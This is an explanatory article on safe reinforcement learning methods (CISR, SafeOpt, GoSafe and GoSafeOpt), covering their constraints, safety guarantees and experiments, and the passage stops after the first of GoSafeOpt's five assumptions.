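# Safe reinforcement learning from Andreas Krause's group: curriculum induction, GoSafe and GoSafeOpt

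## What problem do these methods solve, and what did they build on?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe exploration is the branch of the field that studies how an agent can try new behaviour without violating safety constraints while it is still learning. Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement Learning (CISR), GoSafe and GoSafeOpt are three safe exploration methods dating from 2020 to 2023. In CISR, a second program, the teacher, pulls the agent out of danger. In GoSafe and its successor GoSafeOpt, a robot tries ways of controlling itself that may be unsafe, and switches to a backup before any harm occurs.

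Matteo Turchetta is the only person who co-wrote all three main papers. He and Andreas Krause, both at ETH Zurich, introduced CISR in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) with Andrey Kolobov, Shital Shah and Alekh Agarwal of Microsoft Research. Dominik Baumann, Alonso Marco, Turchetta and Sebastian Trimpe introduced the second method in *GoSafe* (2021). Krause was not an author of that paper, but he joined for an intermediate paper, *Towards Safe Global Optimality in Robot Learning with GoSafe*, and then for the journal article *GoSafeOpt* (2023), whose authors are Bhavya Sukhija, Turchetta, David Lindner, Krause, Trimpe and Baumann.

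### Safety during training and after it

An agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment learns that an action is bad by taking it. Turchetta and colleagues show how many failures this can involve in Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which the agent has to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground. Agents that trained without supervision ended up landing successfully in 90.1% of attempts, but each failed about 1,229 times on average during training. Those failures only use computing time in a simulator, but with a real vehicle they would mean more than a thousand wrecks.

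Requiring an agent to behave safely once training is over is a separate demand from requiring it to behave safely throughout training, including at the start, when it is least competent. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that a designer can tolerate mediocre performance during learning, but that safety has to hold in every episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

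The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives reasons why it is not enough to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. A violation may be rare but catastrophic, and a smooth numerical penalty may not capture it at all. Penalties do not work especially well even for the easier demand, that an agent be safe once trained. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty and counted an agent as safe if its accumulated cost per episode stayed under a set limit. A standard learning algorithm that subtracted costs from rewards met the limit in 88% of the tasks at the easiest level and 25% at the hardest. A version that adjusted the size of the penalty automatically met it in 96% overall, but earned little reward. Penalties cannot meet the second demand, that an agent be safe while it learns,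 because an agent has to incur a penalty to learn from it.

### The constrained Markov decision process

To treat safety separately from reward, researchers usually work with a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It is a model of sequential decisions with a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for which state follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history; that is the "Markov" part. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. Each step brings a reward r, and some states are unsafe. In the version that Turchetta and colleagues use, the agent looks for the policy that solves

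$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{I}(s_t \in \mathcal{D})\Big] \le \kappa .$$

Here s and a are the state and action at time t, D is the set of unsafe states, and the indicator 𝕀 equals 1 when the agent is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping the expected number of visits to unsafe states at or below κ. In this version, unsafe states end the episode, so an agent can visit at most one per run and the expected number of visits equals the probability of an accident. A κ of 0.01 allows, on average, one accident in a hundred runs.

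Tomilin and colleagues note that the problem is still most often stated as a limit on expected cost. But this limit applies only to the final policy, so an algorithm can satisfy it after running any number of disastrous policies during training. Turchetta and colleagues observe that several existing CMDP solvers do violate the constraints while they train. Safe exploration requires the constraint to hold for every policy the agent runs, from the first episode to the last, which is how Wendl and colleagues write it.

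GoSafe and GoSafeOpt use a somewhat different constraint. They require that the worst value reached during a run, for example the smallest distance between a robot arm and an obstacle, never fall below zero. A single collision violates this constraint, even if the average over runs is safe.

### Predicting a trial before running it

A learner that isn't allowed to discover dangers by experiencing them must predict how a trial will go before running it. SafeOpt, which GoSafe directly builds on, makes these predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses a few noisy measurements of an unknown function to predict its value at any new input and estimate how uncertain that prediction is.

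Suppose the input a is a list of policy parameters, such as the gains that determine how hard a controller reacts to an error, and f(a) is the reward from one run with those parameters. The modeller first picks a kernel k(a, a′), a function that states how closely the results at two inputs should go together. After n trials with results y, the prediction μ and its variance σ² are

$$\mu_n(a) = k_n(a)^{\top}(K_n + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_n^2(a) = k(a,a) - k_n(a)^{\top}(K_n + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} k_n(a).$$

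The vector kₙ(a) holds the kernel values between the new input a and the past inputs, the matrix Kₙ holds those between past inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σ_ε² is the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of past results, with weights that depend on how similar their inputs are to a. The variance starts at k(a, a) and shrinks near existing data. The results y do not appear in the variance, so for a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends only on which inputs were tried.

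Bayesian optimization uses such a model to find the best input to a function when every evaluation is expensive, as it is when each one means running a robot. The difficulty is choosing the next trial. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2010), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, point out that always picking the most uncertain input wastes trials on regions where the function is low, while always picking the highest prediction tends to get stuck on a minor peak. Their rule, GP-UCB (for Gaussian process upper confidence bound), adds the two quantities together:

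$$a_n = \arg\max_{a}\ \mu_{n-1}(a) + \beta_n^{1/2}\,\sigma_{n-1}(a).$$

The next trial uses the input for which the predicted value plus a multiple of its uncertainty is highest. This favors inputs where the predicted result is good or very uncertain, and the factor β sets the balance between the two. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for several common kernels, the average shortfall against the best possible input goes to zero as trials accumulate. One version of the proof assumes a limit B on the function's complexity, measured by its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). All the safety guarantees built on the method also use this RKHS norm bound. CISR also uses GP-UCB, but only to tune the teacher's choices.

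As a way of trying things on a robot, GP-UCB is dangerous. The uncertainty bonus sends it towards inputs that nobody has tested.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) kept the statistical model but restricted which inputs the search may try. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the input a with the highest f(a), but every trial must score at least a safety threshold h. One motivating case was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad setting hurts the patient.

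Nobody can do this from nothing. Without at least one input that is safe from the start, the first trial may already fail, and if the function can jump about arbitrarily, trials at one point reveal nothing about the next, as Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, explain. SafeOpt therefore starts from a "seed" of safe inputs and relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast the function can change: moving a distance d changes f by at most L·d. It also needs the RKHS norm bound. A round then goes like this:

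1. For each input, the Gaussian process gives a confidence interval, μ ± β^{1/2}σ. The lower end, l(a), is a pessimistic estimate of f(a). Intervals may only narrow from round to round.
2. The safe set grows. A new input a′ enters if some input a already in the set satisfies l(a) − L·|a − a′| ≥ h. In other words, even if f(a) is as low as the data allow, and even if f falls as steeply as it possibly can between a and a′, it is still above the threshold on arrival.
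3. Within the safe set, SafeOpt picks out the inputs that could still be the best one (the maximisers) and those where a good result could enlarge the safe set (the expanders).
4. The next trial goes to whichever of these has the widest confidence interval, and the model takes in the result.

Without the expanders, the search can get stuck at a local optimum. Sui and colleagues saw this when they tested a simpler method that ran GP-UCB only inside the safe set. It sometimes ignored low-scoring inputs near the edge, and so never pushed the edge outwards.

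They also ran the algorithms on a database of film ratings, where a recommendation counted as "unsafe" if the user had rated the film below the overall average. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below it. Results were similar on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries. GP-UCB quickly violated the safety threshold, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the options it could reach. Both experiments used existing records, so neither put anyone at risk.

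SafeOpt guarantees that every trial stays above the threshold and that, after a finite number of trials, it identifies an input within a chosen tolerance of the best one it can safely reach. Both hold together with a probability that the user sets in advance, say 95%. Whether an engineer can know L and B beforehand is disputed.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause soon applied this approach to robots in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They treated the parameters of a flight controller as the input and the measured flight performance as the function, with a working controller as the seed. Later versions separate the reward from the safety constraints and give each its own Gaussian process.

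### Why SafeOpt cannot cross a gap

The words "safely reach" seriously restrict the guarantee. For example, suppose a controller has a single parameter a between 0 and 10, and a safety margin g(a) that must not fall below zero. The margin is positive between 1 and 4, with a peak of 1.5 at a = 2.5. It drops to −1 at a = 5, returns to zero at 6, and is positive again until 9. The slope is 1 everywhere, up or down. The engineer does not know this curve but has a cautious Lipschitz constant of L = 2 and one safe setting, a = 3. For simplicity, measurements are noise-free, so each trial gives the exact margin. A trial with margin g certifies every setting within a distance of g/L as safe.

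| Trial at a | Measured margin g(a) | Distance certified, g(a)/2 | New right-hand edge of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 3.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 3.875 |
| 3.875 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 3.9375 |

Each trial moves the edge half of the remaining distance to 4, so the edge never passes 4. If the best setting overall is at a = 8, SafeOpt will miss it and return the best setting between 1 and 4.

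A more accurate Lipschitz constant does not help. With the true value, L = 1, the first trial certifies every setting up to 4, where the margin is zero and the process stops. Because g(4) = 0, the margin at any point a to the left of 4 is at most L·(4 − a). Certifying the setting 6 from that point would require a margin of at least L·(6 − a), which is 2L more than that maximum. More trials or better sensors do not help either, because the inequality that keeps SafeOpt safe also confines it to the interval where it started. Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that uses no Lipschitz constant and admits an input whenever its lower confidence bound reaches the threshold. With the usual kernels, this variant does not cross a wide gap either, because far from the data the uncertainty returns to its initial width and the lower bound falls below the threshold.

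Sui and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and compared their algorithm only with the best reachable input. How much the limitation matters depends on whether real problems have separate safe regions. Baumann and colleagues cite linear control systems that have them, and Sukhija and colleagues encountered them when tuning a robot arm.

Baumann and colleagues' solution starts from intervening during a trial, which SafeOpt does not do. SafeOpt chooses the parameters before a trial and sees only the result. But a robot's run takes time, so a computer that monitors the robot's state can stop a bad run partway and switch to a backup policy. CISR's teacher also intervenes during a run, and its protection does not depend on smoothness. Turchetta and colleagues had self-driving cars in mind, where a slight change in steering can make the difference between passing another car and hitting it.

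## How can a teacher keep a learner safe without knowing the task, and did it work?

A parent who can't ride a bicycle can still help a child learn to ride one, first with training wheels and later by running alongside, ready to catch the child. Turchetta and colleagues based CISR (pronounced "Caesar") on this comparison. The learning agent is the student, and the teacher has a fixed set of safeguards, any one of which would keep the student safe throughout training. But a child who always uses training wheels won't learn to balance, so the teacher also has to work out when to use each safeguard.

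### What an intervention does

Each safeguard in CISR, called an intervention, consists of a set of trigger states, D_i, and a reset rule, T_i. When the student enters a trigger state, the teacher overrides its next action and uses the reset rule to move it to a state outside D_i. In all other states, the environment works as usual.

For the student, this amounts to a different environment. Each intervention i turns the original CMDP, M, into an altered one, M_i, with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities:

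$$P_i(s'\mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } s \notin \mathcal{D}_i \\ \mathcal{T}_i(s'\mid s) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{D}_i \end{cases}$$

A rescue brings the student no reward and costs it none. With nothing else in place, the student could learn to rely on rescues, for instance by taking corners too fast because something always catches it. The altered problem therefore limits rescues as well as accidents:

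$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \mathbb{I}(s_t \in \mathcal{D})\Big] \le \kappa_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \mathbb{I}(s_t \in \mathcal{D}_i)\Big] \le \tau_i .$$

D is still the set of unsafe states, κ_i is the expected number of accidents the teacher tolerates per run, and τ_i is the expected number of rescues.

The teacher doesn't need a policy for the student's task, and it doesn't need to tell the student where the trigger states are. It can also use equipment that the student lacks, such as a motion capture system that prevents collisions in a laboratory. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the student must manage without this equipment once training ends.

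### Safe with the teacher, and safe without it

The paper proves one result about safety during training and another about safety afterwards. Training is safe if the trigger states include every unsafe state and no single action can take the student from outside the trigger states into an unsafe one. The second condition means the trigger states form a buffer that the student must enter before it can reach an unsafe state. Inside the buffer, the teacher controls the next step, and the reset rule always moves the student out. This holds for any student policy, including a random one, and however the student learns, but it requires someone to define the buffer correctly.

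After training, the student acts without the teacher. If its policy meets both limits in M_i, and τ_i + κ_i ≤ κ, then the policy also meets the original limit κ in M. To see why, compare runs of the same policy with and without the teacher. The two environments are identical until the student first enters a trigger state, so the chance of ever entering one is the same in both. That chance is at most τ_i, because the expected number of entries is at most τ_i. In the worst case, every run that enters a trigger state without the teacher ends in an accident. Runs that never enter one go as they did under supervision, and they add at most κ_i. An accident ends the run, so no run can count twice, and the total is at most τ_i + κ_i.

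Suppose τ_i = 0.1 and κ_i = 0. The student is then allowed at most one rescue in ten runs on average, and no accidents while the teacher is watching. Without the teacher, at most one run in ten can end in an accident. This satisfies a limit of κ = 0.1, but for κ = 0.01 the teacher has to lower τ_i to 0.01 or less. The bound is cautious because a student that enters the buffer may well get out without help. It applies only to the intervention whose limits the final policy meets, so the teacher can be more lenient earlier in training.

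The guarantee holds only if the student stays within its limits. Turchetta and colleagues assume that students can learn to do this in the time available, but a neural network may fail to.

### How the teacher learns

CISR has two nested loops. In the inner loop a student learns the task, and in the outer loop the teacher learns from its students' results.

1. The teacher settles on a curriculum policy: a sequence of interventions and the conditions for moving from one to the next.
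2. A new student starts training under the first intervention.
3. At regular intervals, the teacher measures the student's average return (its total reward per run) in the current altered environment and how far its rescues exceed the limit. If the return is high enough and the excess low enough, the student moves on to the next intervention and keeps what it has learned.
4. When the student's training time is up, the teacher records its final return. GP-UCB treats the curriculum policy's parameters as the input and this return as the output, and proposes the parameters for the next student, who starts from scratch.

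A curriculum policy with at most K switches has 3K + 1 parameters. These are K + 1 interventions, one for the start and one after each switch, and two thresholds per switch, one for return and one for excess rescues. That is four parameters for one switch and seven for two, few enough for GP-UCB to search with a small number of trials.

The students use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with Lagrange multipliers, which set the penalty for breaking each limit. The penalty increases while the student is over the limit. The student still learns from penalties, but it is mostly penalized for needing rescue rather than for having accidents.

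### Frozen Lake

The first test was a 10×10 grid of slippery ice on which the student has to reach a goal without falling into a lake. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Turchetta and colleagues gave the teacher three interventions. Two are soft resets, which put the student back where it was one step earlier and have τ = 0.1. One acts when the student is one tile from a lake, and the other when it is two tiles away. The third is a hard reset, which acts one tile from a lake, sends the student back to the start, and has τ = 0.

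The teacher could switch twice, and it trained on 30 students. The researchers then trained ten new students with the resulting curriculum and ten with each alternative. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

| Training method | Success rate without the teacher | Average failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset at one tile only | 85.0% | 0 |
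| Soft reset at two tiles only | 82.7% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,075.6 |
| Bandit | 57.4% | 0 |
| Hard reset only | 0% | 0 |

An unsupervised student fell into a lake about once every 36 steps over 110,000 steps of training. Every form of supervision prevented these falls completely, as the theory predicts. The choice of intervention affected only how well the students learned, but that effect was very large.

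Students under the hard reset never succeeded, because it sent them back to the start each time they came near a lake, and they never got far enough to discover the goal. The soft resets let students find the goal, but their progress then stalled, because a student that can undo its last step can carry on after mistakes that would end a real run. The optimised curriculum begins with a soft reset and switches to the hard reset once the student can reach the goal, so that careless steps then send it back to the start.

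"Bandit" is an existing curriculum method with a fixed rule for picking the next stage. It has to try out the interventions afresh on every student, which uses up training time. CISR's teacher tries them out on earlier students instead.

### Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander is harder to supervise because the student can't sense its distance from the ground and the terrain around the pad changes in every run. The interventions keep the craft inside a funnel above the pad. Over the pad, they act when the craft is tilting or moving dangerously. After a rescue, the craft hangs motionless in a safe position. The teacher had two interventions, one with a narrow funnel and one with a wide funnel, and could switch between them once.

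Students trained with only the narrow funnel learned quickly but ended at a success rate of 72.7%, since they never saw much of the space around the pad. The wide funnel is closer to the real task but makes exploration harder, and students trained with only that funnel reached 79.2%. The optimised curriculum started with the narrow funnel and then switched to the wide one. Its students landed successfully in 89.2% of runs, about the same as the 88.5% for students with no teacher, but they failed an average of 1.7 times each during training, compared with 1,251 times without a teacher. Some failures remained because these interventions do not quite meet the condition for safe training.

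Turchetta and colleagues also reused the finished curriculum on students it was not designed for. One group had noisy position sensors, with a typical error of 2.5% of the pad's width. Another had a neural network with one hidden layer instead of two.

| Student | Success, curriculum | Success, no teacher | Training failures, curriculum | Training failures, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (two layers) | 89.2% | 88.5% | 1.7 | 1,251 |
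| Noisy sensors | 83.4% | 86.0% | 2.6 | 1,696 |
| One layer | 92.1% | 94.5% | 1.9 | 1,175 |

The safety benefit carried over almost unchanged, though success fell by two or three percentage points. The noisy students had the help of a third more training, a higher cap on penalties, and a teacher that still saw their exact position. The task and the funnels also stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test whether a curriculum would work for a different task.

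CISR greatly reduced failures during training, but on this task it did not make the trained landers safer. In one set of runs, landers trained with the optimised curriculum failed in 10.5% of deployments, compared with 7.9% for those trained without a teacher.

### What the teacher costs

These results describe students taught after the teacher had finished learning. The paper's appendix gives enough detail to work out what happened before then.

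In Frozen Lake, the teacher tried 10 random curricula and then 20 proposed by GP-UCB, with one student each. Every student trained for 11 units of 10,000 steps, for a total of 3.3 million steps. Learning is noisier in Lunar Lander, so the teacher judged each curriculum by the average of ten students. It tried 4 initial curricula and 10 more from GP-UCB, using 140 students in total. Each trained for 15 units of 100,000 steps, which adds up to 210 million steps, compared with the 1.5 million that a single unsupervised student needs.

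This does, however, keep the number of training accidents low. Even if all 140 students had failed 3.5 times each, the average under the wide funnel alone, they would have had 490 failures in total, well under half as many as one unsupervised student.

But this count leaves out failures during testing. To learn anything, the teacher needs a score for each finished student, and in the experiments it got that score by running the student in the original environment with no rescue. Students from poor curricula were tested this way too. To measure how good the final landers were, the researchers ran each one unsupervised for 200,000 steps. A competent student takes 150 to 250 steps to land, so that is roughly a thousand landings and, at a failure rate of one in ten, a hundred accidents per student. These accidents are harmless in a simulator, but with real spacecraft, testing would destroy far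 more of them than training would.

The framework's remedy is to score students under a special intervention that keeps them safe. The scores would be too low, because a supervised student can do less, but they could still be used to rank the curricula. Turchetta and colleagues describe this option but did not use it in their experiments.

### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published Turchetta and colleagues' paper, also published its reviews. All four reviewers ended up supporting acceptance, but all had reservations.

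One reviewer asked how anybody could define a buffer around the unsafe states without knowing the environment's dynamics, and suspected that designing the interventions in the experiments took "intimate knowledge of the task". Turchetta and colleagues partly concede this in the published paper. The teacher is given its interventions and doesn't need to know the dynamics, but whoever designs them may need an approximate, local understanding. They reply that this is much less than a full model, and cite existing stall prevention systems in aircraft. The aircraft example is fair, but the funnels in Lunar Lander are formulas built around the exact position of the pad, and they still let some accidents through. The same reviewer noted that the teacher relies on the student's return in the experiments, although it supposedly doesn't need to know the student's reward. The reviewer also found a gap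 in an early version of the result about safety after training: a student might avoid every trigger state and still reach an unsafe one. The published version covers that case with κ_i.

Another reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues doubted that the optimisation was necessary, since with only one or two switches, a simple rule such as changing intervention at fixed intervals might work just as well. In response, the researchers added the Bandit comparison, which the reviewer welcomed, and showed that the teacher improves from student to student. They also pointed to the number of possible curricula. The reviewer was not fully convinced, because none of this shows whether most curricula would have worked anyway. The objection seems right, at least for Lunar Lander, where two funnels and one switch allow only four sequences, two of which never change funnel, so an engineer could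 try them by hand. The paper has no comparison with fixed intervals, and it leaves open how well the method would work with a large set of interventions.

The reviewers also raised concerns about the number of earlier students and the lack of any test outside simulation. One wondered whether it is ethical to give the first students a worse education than later ones. The paper's answer for robots is to train the teacher in simulation, or on robots with one set of sensors, and then apply its curriculum to other robots. The transfer results offer some support for this, but they only cover transfer from one simulated setting to another.

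### Curricula without a trained teacher

Later researchers mostly tried to do without the 30 or 140 earlier students. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) instead adjust a safety budget, the total cost an agent may run up in one episode. They add the remaining budget to the state the agent observes. A robot crossing a hazardous area can then act differently depending on how much of its budget it has used, which an ordinary policy cannot do.

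Their method, Simmer, also changes the budget during training, starting strict and loosening it towards the real limit. After each round of training, a feedback controller or a small learning program compares the agent's recent costs with the budget and raises or lowers the budget accordingly. This happens while a single agent trains, so nobody has to prepare a teacher or design resets. On six simulated navigation tasks, a simple version with a preset schedule reduced the rate of safety costs over training by 22% to 30%, compared with the same algorithm without the additions. Sootla and colleagues say that an initial burst of violations is unavoidable and that they have no provable guarantee. They think Simmer suits new tasks about which little is known, while CISR is preferable when a curriculum can carry over from another task.

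Other methods move the limit in the opposite direction, from loose to strict. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents under relaxed constraints, and these agents earned more reward in deployment than agents trained only under the strict ones. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, use a teacher that picks, at each step, the tightest budget under which the current policy still reaches a set level of performance. This helps because an agent rewarded only when it stays within a very small budget may earn nothing at first, and so have nothing to learn from. They used the method on navigation tasks and to make a language model solve mathematics problems in fewer words.

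Whether to begin strict or lenient depends on how much harm a violation does during training. Starting lenient makes sense for a language model that writes too much, since this does almost no harm, but a robot's violation may mean a broken arm. CISR's curriculum in Frozen Lake goes from lenient to strict without any accidents, which is possible only because the resets keep mistakes from doing harm.

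Another option is to change the task. In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) tested curricula in a maze with a hazardous zone between the start and the final goal. An existing method that ignores safety moved the practice goals steadily closer to the final one, and so placed many of them inside the hazard. Their method first picks tasks with low safety costs, then tasks with high reward, and only then approaches the real task. In the maze, it led the agent around the hazard. Among the curriculum methods they compared, theirs exceeded the cost limit by the smallest total amount during training.

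Toonen and Simão, in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (2025), use a hand-made series of tasks with more and more hazards. The agent advances once it has completed enough rounds at an acceptable cost. They criticise CISR for needing several students and for defining safety narrowly, so that only states the agent cannot recover from count as unsafe. CISR does need several students, but the second criticism is a little unfair, since a CISR designer can declare any state unsafe. However, an unsafe state always ends the run, so CISR cannot express small costs that add up.

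Neither of these task-based methods takes control when an agent is about to do damage, so they reduce violations but don't rule them out. Two other later methods, SAILR and SOOPER, still intervene in this way but don't use a curriculum.

Work on safety curricula continued in 2026. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* describes how to generate a sequence of training scenarios that progressively improves a probabilistic safety guarantee. Tomilin and colleagues tested how much curricula help in general by giving agents easier versions of a task before the hardest one. The curriculum made no difference when a simple robot had to navigate to a goal, but it improved results for a walking robot and a humanoid. In a reaching task, it helped every algorithm except one.

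## How can a robot safely try a policy that has not been shown to be safe?

GoSafe, by Baumann and colleagues, lets a robot try a policy that may be dangerous, as long as the computer monitoring it always has a backup policy that would keep the robot safe from its current state onward. The computer switches to a backup before the robot reaches a state where none would keep it safe. It can do this because a dangerous policy takes time to cause a failure.

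A backup policy takes over in the middle of a run, so it must be safe from the robot's state at that moment. The state is the list of quantities that describe the robot, such as its joint angles and speeds. SafeOpt's safe set lists only parameters that are safe from the usual starting state, x₀. GoSafe's safe set instead consists of pairs (a, x), meaning that the policy with parameters a is safe when it starts from state x.

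### GoSafe's three stages

GoSafe begins with ordinary SafeOpt, a safe search over parameters in which every run starts from x₀. Once it has learned all it can this way, to within a set tolerance, GoSafe searches safely over parameters and starting states together. It now also starts runs from other states, but only uses pairs of parameters and starting states that it has already certified as safe. This stage aims to collect backups and the states from which they work, rather than find a better policy. Sometimes the search also connects two safe regions that looked separate when every run started from x₀.

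GoSafe searches globally only after the safe searches. It picks a policy that may be unsafe and runs it from a state for which it has a backup, while the computer checks whether the robot has reached the border of the safe set. A state is on the border if it has a backup but at least one neighbouring state has none. If the robot reaches the border, the computer switches to a backup and records the policy as interrupted. If the run finishes without reaching the border, GoSafe adds the policy to the safe set and returns to the safe searches to explore around it. Baumann and colleagues put the global search last because the safe set would otherwise be so small that the computer would have to stop many of the trials.

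An interrupted policy may still be safe, since the robot may only have left the known area. Whenever the safe set grows, GoSafe checks whether it would still stop each interrupted run at the same state. If not, it may try that policy again.

To say which states are neighbours, GoSafe divides the state space into a grid. A new pair (a′, x′) enters the safe set if, for each constraint i, some pair (a, x) already in the set satisfies

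$$l_n(a,x,i) - L_a\|a-a'\| - L_x\big(\|x-x'\| + \mu\big) \ge 0 .$$

This is SafeOpt's rule with an extra term for the state. Here lₙ is the pessimistic estimate of the safety margin after n trials, L_a and L_x are the Lipschitz constants for parameters and states, and μ is the largest distance between any state and its nearest grid point.

The grid limits GoSafe to simple machines. With 20 values for each state variable, three variables give 8,000 grid points and six give 64 million, and GoSafe has to consider each point with every candidate policy. A coarser grid has fewer points but a larger μ, so the rule certifies less. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, write that SafeOpt is difficult to apply in more than three dimensions because it relies on a discretised domain. Sukhija and colleagues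 apply the same limit to GoSafe's state space. The position and velocity of a robot arm's hand already have six dimensions. Searching over starting states is also difficult in practice, because something has to put the robot into each of those states, including ones in which it is moving.

### Backups from ordinary runs

GoSafeOpt drops the search over starting states and collects its backups from runs it would carry out anyway. Suppose policy a ran safely from x₀ and passed through state x after two seconds. If the robot later reaches x under a different policy, the computer can switch to a, and the robot will repeat the rest of that safe run, because the system is Markovian and how the robot got to x makes no difference.

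Write gᵢ(a, x) for the worst value that constraint i takes during a run of policy a from state x. Then for every state x on a run from x₀,

$$g_i(a,x) \ge g_i(a,x_0),$$

because the rest of a run can't contain a worse moment than the whole run does. GoSafeOpt therefore stores each measured state of a safe run together with that run's policy. In their robot arm experiments, Sukhija and colleagues typically stored 50 to 100 such pairs per run. No grid is necessary, and the number of pairs depends on how many runs there are and how long they last, whatever the dimension of the state.

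The argument fails if the state leaves out something that affects the future. For example, if a motor weakens as it heats up and nobody measures its temperature, a policy that worked when the motor was cold may not work as a backup once it is hot. When the arm had to follow a moving target along a path, Sukhija and colleagues added progress along the path to the state.

The algorithm then works as follows:

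1. **Local safe exploration.** GoSafeOpt runs SafeOpt from x₀ and stores the states that each run visits. It goes on until the safe set has stopped growing and its uncertainty about the policies worth trying has fallen below a tolerance ε.
2. **Global exploration.** Among the policies outside the safe set, it tries the one whose safety is most uncertain, leaving out those it has already interrupted. At each measurement, the computer checks a boundary condition and switches to a backup if the condition fails. If the run finishes without a switch, the policy joins the safe set, its states become new backups, and local exploration resumes. Otherwise the policy goes on a list of interrupted policies, along with the state where the switch took place.
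3. **Retrying.** Local exploration may since have produced a backup for a state that had none. GoSafeOpt checks the boundary condition again at every state on the list, which doesn't require running the robot. If a state now passes, its policy comes off the list and can have another trial.

The search ends when every policy outside the safe set is on the list. GoSafeOpt then recommends the safe policy with the highest pessimistic reward estimate.

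In the earlier one-parameter example, where SafeOpt could never get past setting 4, GoSafeOpt can try the best setting, 8, directly. If the robot stays close enough to states it visited under the settings between 1 and 4, the run finishes, and local exploration can spread from 8. In a trial at the unsafe setting 5, the robot would switch to a safe backup policy.

### When to switch

A robot trying a new policy will hardly ever pass through exactly the same state as before, so the computer has to know how close is close enough. The boundary condition answers this. At the measured state x, the trial continues only if there is some stored pair (a_s, x_s) for which

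$$l_n(a_s,i) \ge L_x\big(\|x-x_s\| + \Xi\big) \quad \text{for every constraint } i .$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- a_s is a stored backup policy, and x_s is a state that the robot visited while running it safely.
- lₙ(a_s, i) is the pessimistic estimate, after n trials, of the worst value of constraint i when a_s runs from x₀. By the Markov argument, it is also a pessimistic estimate for a run from x_s.
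- ‖x − x_s‖ is the distance between the current state and the stored one.
- L_x limits how fast the worst value of a run can change as its starting state changes.
- Ξ (the Greek capital xi) is the furthest the state can move between two measurements.

Suppose there is one constraint and one stored pair, with l = 0.5, L_x = 1 and Ξ = 0.1. The trial may continue as long as 0.5 ≥ distance + 0.1, so up to a distance of 0.4. A robot that is drifting away from the stored state might produce these measurements:

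| Distance from stored state | Guaranteed margin if the backup took over now | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | Continue |
| 0.29 | 0.21 | Continue |
| 0.38 | 0.12 | Continue |
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Switch |

The measurement that triggers the switch is only just over the limit, and the backup still works. It always will, because the last measurement that passed was at most 0.4 away and the next can be at most 0.5 away, where the guaranteed margin reaches zero. Without Ξ in the condition, the trial would have continued at 0.47, and the next measurement might have been 0.57 away, where no margin is left.

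With many stored pairs, each x_s is the centre of a ball of radius l/L_x − Ξ, using the smallest l if there are several constraints. The robot may go anywhere that at least one ball covers. A policy that only just satisfies its constraints is safe but has no ball, so it can't support exploration. When the computer has to switch, it picks the backup with the largest guaranteed margin at the current state.

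The check is fast because the values of l are available before the trial, so the computer only has to calculate distances while the robot moves. Measuring more often makes Ξ smaller and the balls larger. Measurement errors make Ξ larger and the balls smaller. If the position error of each measurement is almost certainly below 0.05, the comparison between two measured states may be off by 0.1. Sukhija and colleagues add this amount to Ξ, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.4 to 0.3. They also accept a further small probability that the check is wrong.

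GoSafe's proofs, by contrast, assume that the computer measures the state continuously. For real sensors, Baumann and colleagues suggest switching some distance before the border. The engineer chooses that distance to suit the robot and its sampling rate.

### The five assumptions

GoSafeOpt's guarantees rest on five assumptions:

1. **A safe starting policy.** The engineer knows at least one policy that is safe from x₀. It can perform badly. For a mobile robot, a policy under which it barely moves might do.
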